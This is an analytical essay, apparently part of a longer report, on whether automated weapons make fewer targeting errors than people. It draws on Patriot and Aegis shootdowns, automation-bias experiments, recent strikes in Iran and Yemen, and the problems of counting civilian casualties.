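In an invented example, software proposes 100 attacks, 10 of them wrong, and a wary operator approves 30 percent of the wrong ones, so three wrong attacks go ahead. An upgrade then cuts the wrong proposals to four, but the operator has come to trust the software and approves 90 percent of them, or 3.6 on average. The team does slightly worse even though the software makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

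### How Patriot crews learned to trust the computer

General Michael Vane asked for a study of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. He suspected that operators had stopped paying attention to their displays and trusted the computer absolutely. Hawley recalls that Vane wanted to know how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In the summer and autumn of 2004, Hawley's team read inquiry documents, interviewed people at the Army's air-defence base and watched crews train. The team agreed that the crews had shown automation bias, but traced it to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

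The trouble began with what Hawley calls "undisciplined automation". Engineers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew. They paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether a crew could do them, how to train for them, or how they affected the reliability of crew and computer together. One of the tasks was noticing when the computer had misclassified an object, which is hard for someone who has rarely seen it make a mistake.

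Several operational tests before the war had shown the Army that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. Developers didn't fully fix the fault in later software, and the crews' training and operating procedures didn't cover it. The Army assumed that operators could make up for the fault but never tested whether they could. Hawley also blames his own profession. Human-factors specialists kept assessing Patriot as if crews still operated it by hand, and they let others dismiss the problems they found as training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed.

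Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made crews more confident. Their units came to value reacting quickly, firing early and "trusting the system without question". The Army then reduced crews' training and experience levels. Crews practised drills by rote, and inexperienced soldiers often held key battery and battalion positions. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

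Hawley had described the dangers behind the two shootdowns in an unpublished paper in 1992, so his explanation does not rest only on hindsight. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But crews with the same training and the same trust in the computer also shot down nine ballistic missiles. Hawley's account explains why crews failed to catch the computer's mistakes, but not how often such failures happen. He says his field is good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make and very weak at predicting their number.

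Army investigators also disagreed about who was to blame for the F/A-18. The board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, the officer overseeing the batteries, for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. An analyst who relied on the board would record an operator's error, and one who relied on Hawley would record a failure by the Army as an institution, although in both accounts the computer had reported a missile that did not exist.

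According to the British inquiry, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. If Hawley is right, the crew could have done very little to check the computer's result before giving approval. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

### Earlier chances to save the F/A-18

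Larry Lewis, who wrote CNA's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, thinks the debate over human control concentrates too much on the moment of firing. Lewis lists other points at which people could have prevented the shootdown:

- Planners put Patriot batteries in the Karbala Gap.
- Planners did not set up corridors for aircraft returning to base.
- The crew of the E-3 radar aircraft did not work with other units towards a shared picture of the airspace.
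- Patriot operators did not keep track of nearby aircraft or try to match their own tracks with other available information, because their training and doctrine did not emphasise it.
- Nobody communicated the decision to engage to higher commanders, who might have known more.

Some of these chances were more realistic than others. Keeping the batteries out of the Karbala Gap would have left troops exposed to the chemical attack that commanders feared, and a ballistic missile may arrive before a battery's crew can consult anyone. Return corridors seem to have had the fewest drawbacks. Even if the radar track was false, as Hawley believes, they might have helped by keeping the jet away from where the missile was heading.

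The list is more useful as evidence that a crew's error rate depends partly on planners and other units than as proof that the shootdown was a human error. Every item on it is something people did or failed to do, but people also wrote the software that misclassified the jet. If any earlier human decision were enough to make an error human, machines would never make errors, and the claim that they make fewer than people would be true by definition.

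### The Vincennes and the opposite mistake

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two main forms of automation bias. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission when they follow its wrong advice, as the Patriot crews did. The crew of the US cruiser Vincennes made the reverse mistake in 1988 by failing to use information that was largely correct.

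The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American warship, the Stark, a year before. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew reported it as military and descending, and the ship shot down the plane, Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people.

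People who favour automation, such as Arkin and Heller, cite the Vincennes as a human failure, but Hawley uses it as a warning about automation. He groups it with the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident as evidence, available in Patriot's early years, that people struggle to supervise complex automated systems.

Arkin and Heller are probably right that the passengers would have lived if the crew had believed their computer. But this doesn't show Aegis would have done better alone. In its fully automatic setting, Aegis fires at whatever meets criteria that people chose beforehand, and a captain expecting an attack might have chosen criteria that the airliner met. Hawley's reading also has some merit, because correct data helps little if a frightened crew can't take it in.

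Kahn and colleagues also compare how the Army runs Patriot with how the Navy runs Aegis. The systems have similar automatic functions, so much of the difference comes from the two services.

| | Patriot in the Army | Aegis in the Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Can it fire without human action? | Yes, unless someone stops it | Yes, unless someone stops it |
| Usual practice | Automatic mode, the default in 2002 guidance | Several qualified sailors help identify each track |
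| Training | Rote drills | Warnings that the equipment may be faulty |
| Error discussed | Crews accepted wrong classifications | Crew misread correct information |

Kahn and colleagues conclude only that each approach carries its own risks, although the Navy's sounds safer. They don't give the number of engagements for either system, so their comparison can't show which service makes fewer errors. The approaches may also differ less under pressure. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning, but it told sailors who were short of time and had no correct reply to assume that the contact was an enemy. Patriot's software likewise treated the Tornado's lack of a reply as a sign that it was hostile.

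### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can isolate the effect of a machine's advice by giving it to some people and not to others. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with instruments that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it noticed the event about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that their instruments contradicted.

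Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran a larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

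Neither experiment tested missile crews, and none of the participants feared for their lives, so we can't apply the percentages directly to combat. But the experiments suggest that an operator's error rate can change when a computer starts giving advice, and that it depends on how much the operator knows about such computers. An army that measures how well its crews identify aircraft on their own therefore can't assume that they will catch the computer's mistakes at the same rate.

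### The Gettysburg, December 2024

Kahn and colleagues published their comparison in November 2024. The next month the Gettysburg, a Navy cruiser equipped with Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators found the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Kahn and colleagues had associated that mistake with Patriot, but the Gettysburg's crew made it even though the Navy trains its sailors to doubt their equipment.

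The strike group was under attack from Yemen's Houthi forces, who had fired drones and cruise missiles. The returning jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown" contacts, and the crew took them for cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The IFF system, which should have identified the jets as friendly, had malfunctioned. The sailors on watch didn't know this, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been failing for days, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. A helicopter landing had also forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. Navy officials later said the software problem affecting IFF existed across the fleet.

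The people involved also made mistakes. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group and had not helped plan that day's mission. Some of the crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. Air Force Times' *five minutes of chaos how the navy shot down its own jet* (2025) reports that the first sign of something seriously wrong came when the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks on a supposed missile. Both airmen ejected and survived. The crew of the other jet watched a missile pass one or two plane lengths behind them.

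The investigation held the captain responsible. It found that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented it. The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup among the crew and poor cohesion across the group. It doesn't mention the faulty equipment. A researcher who classified accidents from such summaries would record this one as purely human error.

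The Navy may well be right to hold a captain responsible for what his ship does, but a finding of responsibility doesn't show whether people or equipment caused an error. If navies routinely hold captains responsible when equipment fails, their records will make people look more error-prone, and machines less so, than they are.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

The loss of three American F-15s over Kuwait on 1 March 2026 could count against either a person or a machine. American and Kuwaiti officials acknowledged friendly fire within days but did not explain how it happened, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, but according to New Lines, most opinion pointed to a Patriot battery. If a pilot fired, the incident would add three aircraft to the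 human record. If a Patriot did, it would add three to the aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003, more than doubling the total. Despite its title, the New Lines article does not establish that AI played any part.

An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. US Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). That description leaves open whether the pilot misread a correct display, the display was wrong, or someone else passed on a bad identification. Both incidents belong in a count of friendly fire, but neither can support a claim about people or machines until investigators publish the causes.

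### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. The findings known so far come mainly from officials who told reporters about an unreleased Pentagon review. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon publish its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, military leaders still hadn't ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Egypt Independent, 2026), a reprinted CNN report.

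The officials' account, which Bloomberg reported in September, lists outdated intelligence and images, staff cuts and too much reliance on artificial intelligence. A Chinese summary of American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives more detail. Analysts had identified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and American analysts noticed the change by 2019, but they recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

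Some staff at Central Command expected the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir, to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, those staff were relying on the software for a check that Palantir said it was not responsible for. Hawley found the same kind of gap in Patriot, whose designers had never worked out which tasks remained for the crew.

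Officials gave a broader account than Erfan's headline, which says that the Pentagon blamed AI. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that officials cited outdated targeting data rather than a fault in the technology. In a narrow sense, the software may have worked as designed. If so, a count of machine errors could leave out Minab, even though officials thought reliance on a machine had contributed to the deaths.

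It is hard to say whether planners working without Maven would have spared the school. They would have had the same outdated database, and people have long bombed the wrong targets because of old intelligence. But a planner who didn't expect software to catch inconsistencies might have looked at a recent image. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

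According to Moffett, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was probably a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the target was lawful. By this reasoning, the attacking state is responsible for verifying the target, however it divides the work between analysts and software.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

Russian drones killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Moffett, who wrote a book on military AI, the drones were flying beyond their operators' control. Their developers had trained them to find fuel canisters, and the drones had identified some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near people who were running for shelter. Moffett calls the attack the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

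His account links to a New York Times report, not an official inquiry, so it calls for some caution. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a drone miscalculated its path or suffered damage or interference. But if the account is right, this case is closer to a pure machine error than any of the others, because nobody approved the final attack.

People's decisions also contributed to the deaths. They chose fuel canisters as a type of target and sent the drones to a city with no way to call them back. A drone that flew perfectly would still have exploded near a petrol station while civilians were looking for shelter. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime.

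### What to compare

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley recommended a way around the problem of attributing errors to crew or machine. He wanted the Army to analyse and test "the manned system in its organizational context", because testing the hardware alone gives a biased picture of how a weapon will perform. For Patriot, that system includes the radar, the software, the crew and their training, the firing procedure and the links to other units. A comparison of error rates should use the same unit, counting each wrongful attack once against the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures that produced it.

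CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people or objects. If states treated each crew and its machine as one system, they could do this without first deciding whose fault each attack was. For example, after the 2003 shootdowns the Army added a feature to Patriot called Weapon Safe, which stops the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents. Researchers could compare batteries using Weapon Safe with batteries in automatic mode, provided that both face similar threats. Since the radar and missiles would be the same, the comparison would show the effect of requiring consent, including any incoming missiles that got through because of it.

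A government that claims a weapon will save civilians is making a claim about how its forces will use it, and civilians will face the software and the crew together. The same applies to a fully autonomous weapon, since somebody still decides where to send it and what it may attack. Advocates of automation might object that judging software and crew together blames good software for bad crews. An engineer choosing between two classification programs does need to test them without the crew, but that test alone can't support the government's claim.

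A comparison of automated weapons with human pilots has to treat outside failures the same way for both. If a jet's broken transponder and a missing data link count against Patriot, then the wrong information that ground forces gave the A-10 pilots at Nasiriyah has to count against the pilots.

Judging crew and machine as one system also leaves less evidence about each system, because a change in procedure can create a partly new one. After the Tornado's loss, commanders began keeping Patriot launchers on standby, so the two shootdowns of 2003 happened under different firing procedures. A strict analyst would have to divide the war's 11 engagements between the two procedures.

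## What is known about human error rates

American research on civilian casualties in Afghanistan provides the closest thing to a human baseline for decisions to use force. It explains fairly well how soldiers come to attack the wrong people, but is much less informative about how often they do.

### The Joint Civilian Casualty Study

Between 2006 and 2009, American forces in Afghanistan kept killing more civilians than their commanders thought acceptable. After each incident they investigated, changed their guidance and promised that it would not happen again, but the incidents continued. Larry Lewis, the CNA analyst who studied the Patriot shootdowns, described this cycle in an article quoted in *Playing a blinder*, a post about civilian casualties on the blog Geographical Imaginations. He says the cycle ended only after General David Petraeus asked for an outside review, the Joint Civilian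 Casualty Study of 2010.

Lewis wrote the study with Sarah Sewall of Harvard, according to The Nation (2013). They examined every potential civilian casualty incident over several years and compared how likely different forces were to cause civilian casualties. The military classified the full study, so outsiders know its findings mainly from an executive summary and from Lewis's later papers.

Lewis wrote one of these papers, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), for JCOA, the Joint Staff's lessons-learned division. He calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. CNA later put its share at about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused. Soldiers made many of these mistakes in what they believed was self-defence, for example after seeing someone dig beside a military road or a driver ignore a warning to stop.

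The figure of one half is probably the best available, but it has weaknesses. Reliable casualty numbers exist only from 2009, the eighth year of the war, when the NATO-led force set up reporting procedures and assigned staff to track casualties. The study's evidence on earlier incidents presumably comes from poorer records. Misidentification may also be undercounted, because soldiers who never learn that they shot a civilian will record the death as an enemy's.

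Few people outside the government have been able to check the work. CNA's *Civilian Harm Mitigation* states that the organisation has led or contributed to every American assessment of the subject, and lists several Pentagon offices among its clients. Those ties gave Lewis access to classified records, but they mean that much of the evidence on human error comes from one small group of analysts. *Recounting the Dead* (Shortland, Sari and Nader, 2017) noted that there was little data-driven analysis of civilians killed by the NATO-led force beyond annual reports.

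### Kunar and Uruzgan

On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in the mountains of Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. Fighters had attacked the post every day for a week and had used a position near that spot before. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. An hour later the district police told the unit that the attack had killed a girl and wounded four other people. All five were aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass.

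Software trained on enough pictures of farm tools might have recognised the sickle. JCOA notes that long-range optics can help troops tell a long-handled tool from a weapon, so better optics would have helped the soldiers too. An unmanned weapon could also have waited for a hostile act, because no soldiers would have been at risk. But a machine that relied on headscarves to recognise women would have made the same mistake as the soldiers, and in one that took the week's attacks into account, those attacks would also have raised the estimated chance of another. The soldiers' main error was to infer an intention from people moving rocks. For a machine to judge the same scene, a programmer would have to decide in advance which kinds of digging look hostile.

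The attack in Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010 involved many more people and took much longer. *Improving Lethal Action* (Lewis 2014) reconstructs it from the military's investigation. An American Special Forces team was waiting for daylight to search a village when it received intelligence that the enemy was about to attack. The crew of a Predator drone, working from an air base in Nevada, saw two SUVs driving towards the team and assumed they were hostile. During the three and a half hours that the crew watched, the vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and moved about 12 kilometres away from the team. A pickup truck joined them along the way.

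Analysts trained to interpret the drone's video were also watching it from another base. They had no direct link to the team, so the drone crew passed on the analysts' observations and altered them in the process.

| What the analysts reported | What the crew said |
|---|---|
| Children, also described as adolescents | Teenagers, and later "military aged males" |
| Vehicles that seemed to be leaving the area | Vehicles that might be moving to attack from the side |
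| Nothing about weapons in one particular vehicle | The analysts had seen two weapons in it |

The team called in helicopters, which fired missiles and then rockets. The pilots stopped when they saw people running in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women wear. CNA counts 23 civilian casualties, and Geographical Imaginations puts the number killed at 15 to 21. The military had been preparing another plan, to use helicopters to stop the vehicles and find out who was inside, but the strike came first.

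Investigators concluded that the drone crew "deprived the ground commander of vital information", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). They also found no urgent need to attack. The rules allowed troops to fire in self-defence at an "imminent" threat, even if it was not immediate, and the team applied this to vehicles miles away.

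Advocates of automation can fairly point out that software has none of the eagerness heard on the recording, where one remark was that the truck "would make a beautiful target". But better image recognition would not have solved the main problem, because trained people had already spotted the children. A program that sent the analysts' words straight to the team would probably have done more good. An autonomous weapon in place of the helicopters would have relied on information from people, and it would also have fired if they had entered the vehicles as hostile. It might also have kept firing. The pilots stopped because of something they noticed themselves, and a weapon would check for civilians between shots only if its programmers had thought of that beforehand.

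### A share of casualties is not an error rate

The half of civilian casualties attributed to misidentification is a share of casualties, not of engagements, so it doesn't measure how often soldiers were wrong. The 17 percent friendly-fire figure from 2003 has the same limitation.

Misidentification's share of civilian deaths can rise even when soldiers misidentify fewer people. In a hypothetical example, 50 civilians die in one year through misidentification and 50 through collateral damage. The next year, better training cuts misidentification deaths to 40 and better bombs cut collateral deaths to 20. Misidentification now accounts for two-thirds of the deaths instead of half, although it caused ten fewer. Something similar may have happened in Afghanistan, because the United States had put more effort into reducing collateral damage than misidentification.

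Lewis distinguishes engagements in general from civilian casualty incidents, the engagements that harmed civilians. Casualties per incident measure how deadly these failures were, but measuring how common they were requires a rate per engagement. He used classified numbers to compare such rates for drones and crewed aircraft, but the published result is only the ratio between the two.

Lewis's 2014 paper uses figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism to list 176 reported American operations in Yemen, of which 27, or 15 percent, killed civilians. This rough rate combines misidentification with collateral damage and leaves out any deaths that reporters never heard about. It also comes from the hunt for suspected terrorists, so it can't be used as an error rate for soldiers under fire.

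Raw totals can also mislead. In the first half of 2005, American troops in Iraq killed or injured more than 500 civilians at checkpoints and around convoys, mostly people who had seemed to ignore warnings. That was eight times the highest figure for a similar period in Afghanistan. JCOA cautions that the two countries differed in traffic, roads and the location of troops. Soldiers in Iraq may have been at least as careful with each approaching car, but comparing error rates would require a count of those cars, and nobody seems to have made one.

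### The shots that soldiers did not fire

A soldier's decision to let a suspicious car through usually leaves no record. If human judgement protects civilians in ways a machine could not, much of the evidence would lie in decisions like this.

At United Nations talks in 2017, an observer worried that an autonomous weapon would not notice that an apparent attacker was mentally ill. CNA replies that soldiers in Afghanistan sometimes failed to notice this too, and killed several people who turned out to be mentally ill or impaired. These cases show that soldiers are not reliable at this, but not how often they fail, because a soldier who looked again at a confused man and waited would have had nothing to report.

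An attack near Basra in March 2003 shows how easily such caution could go unrecorded. Two American A-10 pilots saw orange objects on a convoy and wondered whether they were panels marking friendly forces. They asked their controller, who told them that no friendly troops were nearby. The pilots decided that the objects were rockets and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four. If the controller had answered correctly, the pilots would have flown on, and nobody would have written the case study that records their question.

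In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers, describes a mistake he made in eastern Afghanistan in August 2009, during a firefight that had already lasted twenty hours. Intercepted radio messages suggested the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting machines make the decision in close combat, where soldiers have to judge intent and context.

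His argument may be right, but in his example a soldier's judgement failed. Cases where officers received equally convincing reports and correctly held fire would be better evidence, but armies seldom count them.

Combat records mostly contain the people whom soldiers shot, whereas engineers testing target-recognition software also count every civilian it correctly leaves alone. Comparing the two is biased against soldiers, because it leaves out the civilians they chose not to shoot. Training exercises could partly fill this gap, because the instructors know which figures are civilians and can count how often trainees decide not to shoot them.

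### How the baseline moved after 2009

Human error rates also change with training and procedure. President Hamid Karzai began asking the NATO-led force to reduce civilian casualties in 2005. New rules that year and directives in 2007 and 2008 did not stop the worst incidents. In May 2009 an American air attack in Bala Balouk district killed at least 26 civilians, by the American estimate. U.S. Central Command (2009) admitted that it would never determine the exact toll. General Stanley McChrystal, who took over the NATO-led force soon afterwards, made protecting Afghans a priority.

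Many of the changes that followed took effect before anyone aimed a weapon, so soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Planners looked for risks to civilians in advance and placed snipers early so that troops would need artillery or bombs less often. Surveillance teams learned what normal life in an area looked like, which made it easier to tell a farmer's routine from preparations for an ambush. Trainers used real incidents to teach soldiers to wait when they could.

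The Joint Civilian Casualty Study found a flaw that had remained through four versions of the commander's directive on the use of force. The flaw is classified. According to Lewis, the corrected version that Petraeus issued in 2010 markedly reduced civilian casualties from airstrikes. A study the next year sorted several hundred incidents by cause, and the NATO-led force changed its practices again in early 2012.

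Civilian casualties caused by international forces fell. Lewis and his colleagues found no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in casualties among the troops. More of American special operations forces' missions succeeded as their rate of civilian casualties declined. Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm* reports that civilian casualties fell through 2013 while troop numbers and the pace of operations rose. If so, the rate fell faster than the total. But international troops were already withdrawing by 2012, so the later part of the decline may partly reflect fewer operations.

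This before-and-after comparison has no group of soldiers who kept the old rules, and the enemy was changing its tactics at the same time. Still, better record-keeping usually makes casualties appear to rise, so a fall while the records were improving is fairly good evidence that the reforms worked. The finding about drawbacks is weaker, since analysts may have missed some that were hard to measure. The reforms also did not work everywhere. The Uruzgan attack came eight months after McChrystal's changes, and JCOA found that some guidance had accidentally removed nonlethal options.

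Some improvements needed no new technology. On 12 February 2010, American snipers killed a man who had climbed out of a ditch holding what looked like a weapon. Afghan police posted with the snipers realised he was a local farmer. JCOA notes that joint operations with Afghan forces tended to harm fewer civilians, and suggests that local troops may be better at judging what behaviour is normal.

The human error rate changes with training and procedures. Comparing a new machine with the soldiers of 2008 may credit it with an improvement that training had achieved by 2012. It is fairer to compare the machine with well-trained people under good procedures, because a state that wants fewer mistakes can pay for those instead. Such people already use machines, since drones supply much of the surveillance that shows what normal life looks like.

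Advocates might answer that many armies will never train their soldiers so well, and that civilians have to live with the soldiers who are actually sent. That argument is reasonable where an army has tried to improve and failed, but much less persuasive from an army that has cut its own safeguards and then cites its soldiers' mistakes as a reason to automate. Armies also fail to retain what they learn. Lessons from the Iraqi checkpoints didn't reach Afghanistan, and those about airstrikes in Afghanistan didn't reach the NATO forces that bombed Libya in 2011.

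### Counting the dead in Yemen

Any measured error rate also depends on how many of the errors are found. The Pentagon must report to Congress each year on the civilians its forces have killed. Its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025, delivered in August 2026, lists 153 people killed and 243 injured, all in three airstrikes on Yemen during a campaign against the Houthi movement. For 2024 the Pentagon had counted two deaths, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

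Other organisations counted more deaths. Airwars, a British monitoring group that documents harm strike by strike, gives its count in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The Yemen Data Project counted at least 238 dead, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), by the Yemeni organisation Mwatana for Human Rights, covers a longer period.

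| Who counted | Period | Incidents | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | 2025 | 3 | 153 |
| Airwars | Seven-week campaign, spring 2025 | At least 30 | At least 224 |
| Mwatana for Human Rights | December 2023 to May 2025 | 46 | 213 |

The military and Airwars nearly agree on the strikes they both assessed. For an attack on the port of Ras Isa, the military accepted 80 deaths and Airwars had found at least 84. For a strike in Sanaa, the military's figure was five and Airwars had initially reported three or four. Most of the gap comes from incidents that the military has not accepted. Airwars had referred all three accepted strikes to the military, which was still assessing 15 others.

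The official count includes about two-thirds of the deaths that Airwars found but only a tenth of the incidents. The campaign involved more than 1,000 strikes, so about 0.3 percent of them killed civilians according to the official figures, and about 3 percent according to Airwars. Both percentages are rough, because one incident can involve several strikes, and neither separates misidentification from collateral damage. But the tenfold difference between them is larger than most improvements claimed for new weapons.

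The Department of War argues that outside groups often rely on media reports, which can be incomplete or wrong, and lack its intelligence and planning records. This is fair, and Mwatana's lower death toll over a longer period shows that independent counts differ too. Local witnesses may also describe a dead fighter as a civilian. But the military's assessors visited none of the three sites in Yemen and interviewed no witnesses, because the area was contested. Their report is also inconsistent about the strike near Saada. Its table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but its text reverses the two numbers.

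### Errors that never enter the count

Some civilian deaths are missing from the Pentagon's count because of how the military defines a civilian. US forces killed more than 120 people in attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific in 2025, according to The Intercept, and the Pentagon counted no civilians among them. The Trump administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists", but a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking. The Pentagon's count leaves out people who have lost their protection as civilians by taking part in hostilities. If the military kills someone it wrongly believes has done so, it leaves that person out too. In Uruzgan, women's clothing revealed the mistake, but if the convoy had carried only men, the dead might still be recorded as insurgents.

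Official counts also take years to settle. The report on 2025 added eight deaths from an operation in Iraq in January 2018. It also added a teenager killed by a strike in Somalia in April 2018, after investigators re-examined the footage with new methods. A weapon that entered service last year will therefore tend to have a cleaner record than an older one, if only because investigators have had less time to find its errors.

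Most armed forces publish less than the United States does. Britain took part in the air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and for years its Ministry of Defence acknowledged only one civilian death from British strikes there. Researchers can't check that count against the coalition's figures, because the coalition's policy is to attribute civilian casualties to the coalition as a whole and not to any one country. An error rate calculated from the British records would be close to zero, however well or badly British pilots had identified their targets.

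### The Pentagon's civilian-harm offices

Investigating such deaths takes staff, and the Pentagon has lost many of the people who did this work. In August 2021 an American missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. According to ProPublica, that strike and a New York Times investigation of other airstrikes prompted the Pentagon to adopt a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm. The plan called for specialist staff across the military's commands. The Pentagon also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and began building a database to record incidents in a standard form.

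The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025 (DoD OIG 2026). That month, senior officials proposed shrinking or abolishing the programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but staff left, and the Army stopped funding the database before it opened. None of the objectives was fully complete by the plan's September 2025 deadline. The inspector general warned that the department might be failing to follow its own policy on civilian casualties, which federal law requires it to have. The department's policy chief replied that reviews were under way and rejected a recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law.

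During 2025 the centre's staff fell from 40 to nine, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one, though NPR (2026) reports that the command lost the whole team. The centre has developed an AI assistant that helps staff analyse where civilians are likely to be. In one Army exercise it cut the time such assessments took by 97 percent, but that figure doesn't show whether the assessments were any good.

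Officials at the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the DoD OIG that the cuts increase the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. If they are right, the cuts could lead to more errors while reducing the number recorded. In May 2026 Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that the command had one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used against Iran. That ratio, 0.007 percent, shows how little the command was investigating and can't be used as an error rate. Airwars has documented hundreds of incidents in the same war.

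Defense One (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon could soon revive part of the programme. According to NPR, all the commanders consulted opposed the cuts. In September, however, the United States sent no delegation when a civilian-protection group it had helped to found met at NATO headquarters (Allam and Rose, 2026).

### When investigators look harder at one side

The tenfold gap in Yemen suggests how badly unequal investigation could distort a comparison. Suppose people wrongly harm civilians in 3 percent of strikes and a machine in 1 percent. The table shows how the comparison changes if investigators find every error on one side and only a tenth on the other.

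| Who gets the thorough investigation | Recorded human rate | Recorded machine rate | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3% | 1% | Machine 3 times better |
| Only the machine | 0.3% | 1% | Machine over 3 times worse |
| Only the people | 3% | 0.1% | Machine 30 times better |

Either distortion could happen. Journalists and monitoring groups would probably look closely at any attack by an autonomous weapon, because they are new and controversial. The weapon's own sensor recordings might also reveal its mistakes, whereas there may be no video of a soldier shooting a driver at a checkpoint.

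Armies are likely to send machines where they have no troops nearby to see who died, and JCOA found that casualties from air attacks were harder to assess than others. If the software labelled a man as a fighter and nobody visited the site, the official record might repeat the label. Sending the same investigators to a random sample of strikes by machines and by people, whether or not anyone complained, would remove much of this bias.

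## Field comparisons: drones and AI-assisted strikes

Two studies have compared how often strikes harm civilians with and without a new technology in real operations. One covers armed drones in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011. Crews flew the drones remotely and decided when to fire, so the study tests whether better sensors and more precise weapons reduce harm, not whether machines choose targets better than people. The other covers American strikes in Somalia before and after image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. In both, strikes harmed civilians more often with the new technology than without it, but it is harder to say how much of the difference the technology caused.

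### Ten times the risk per engagement

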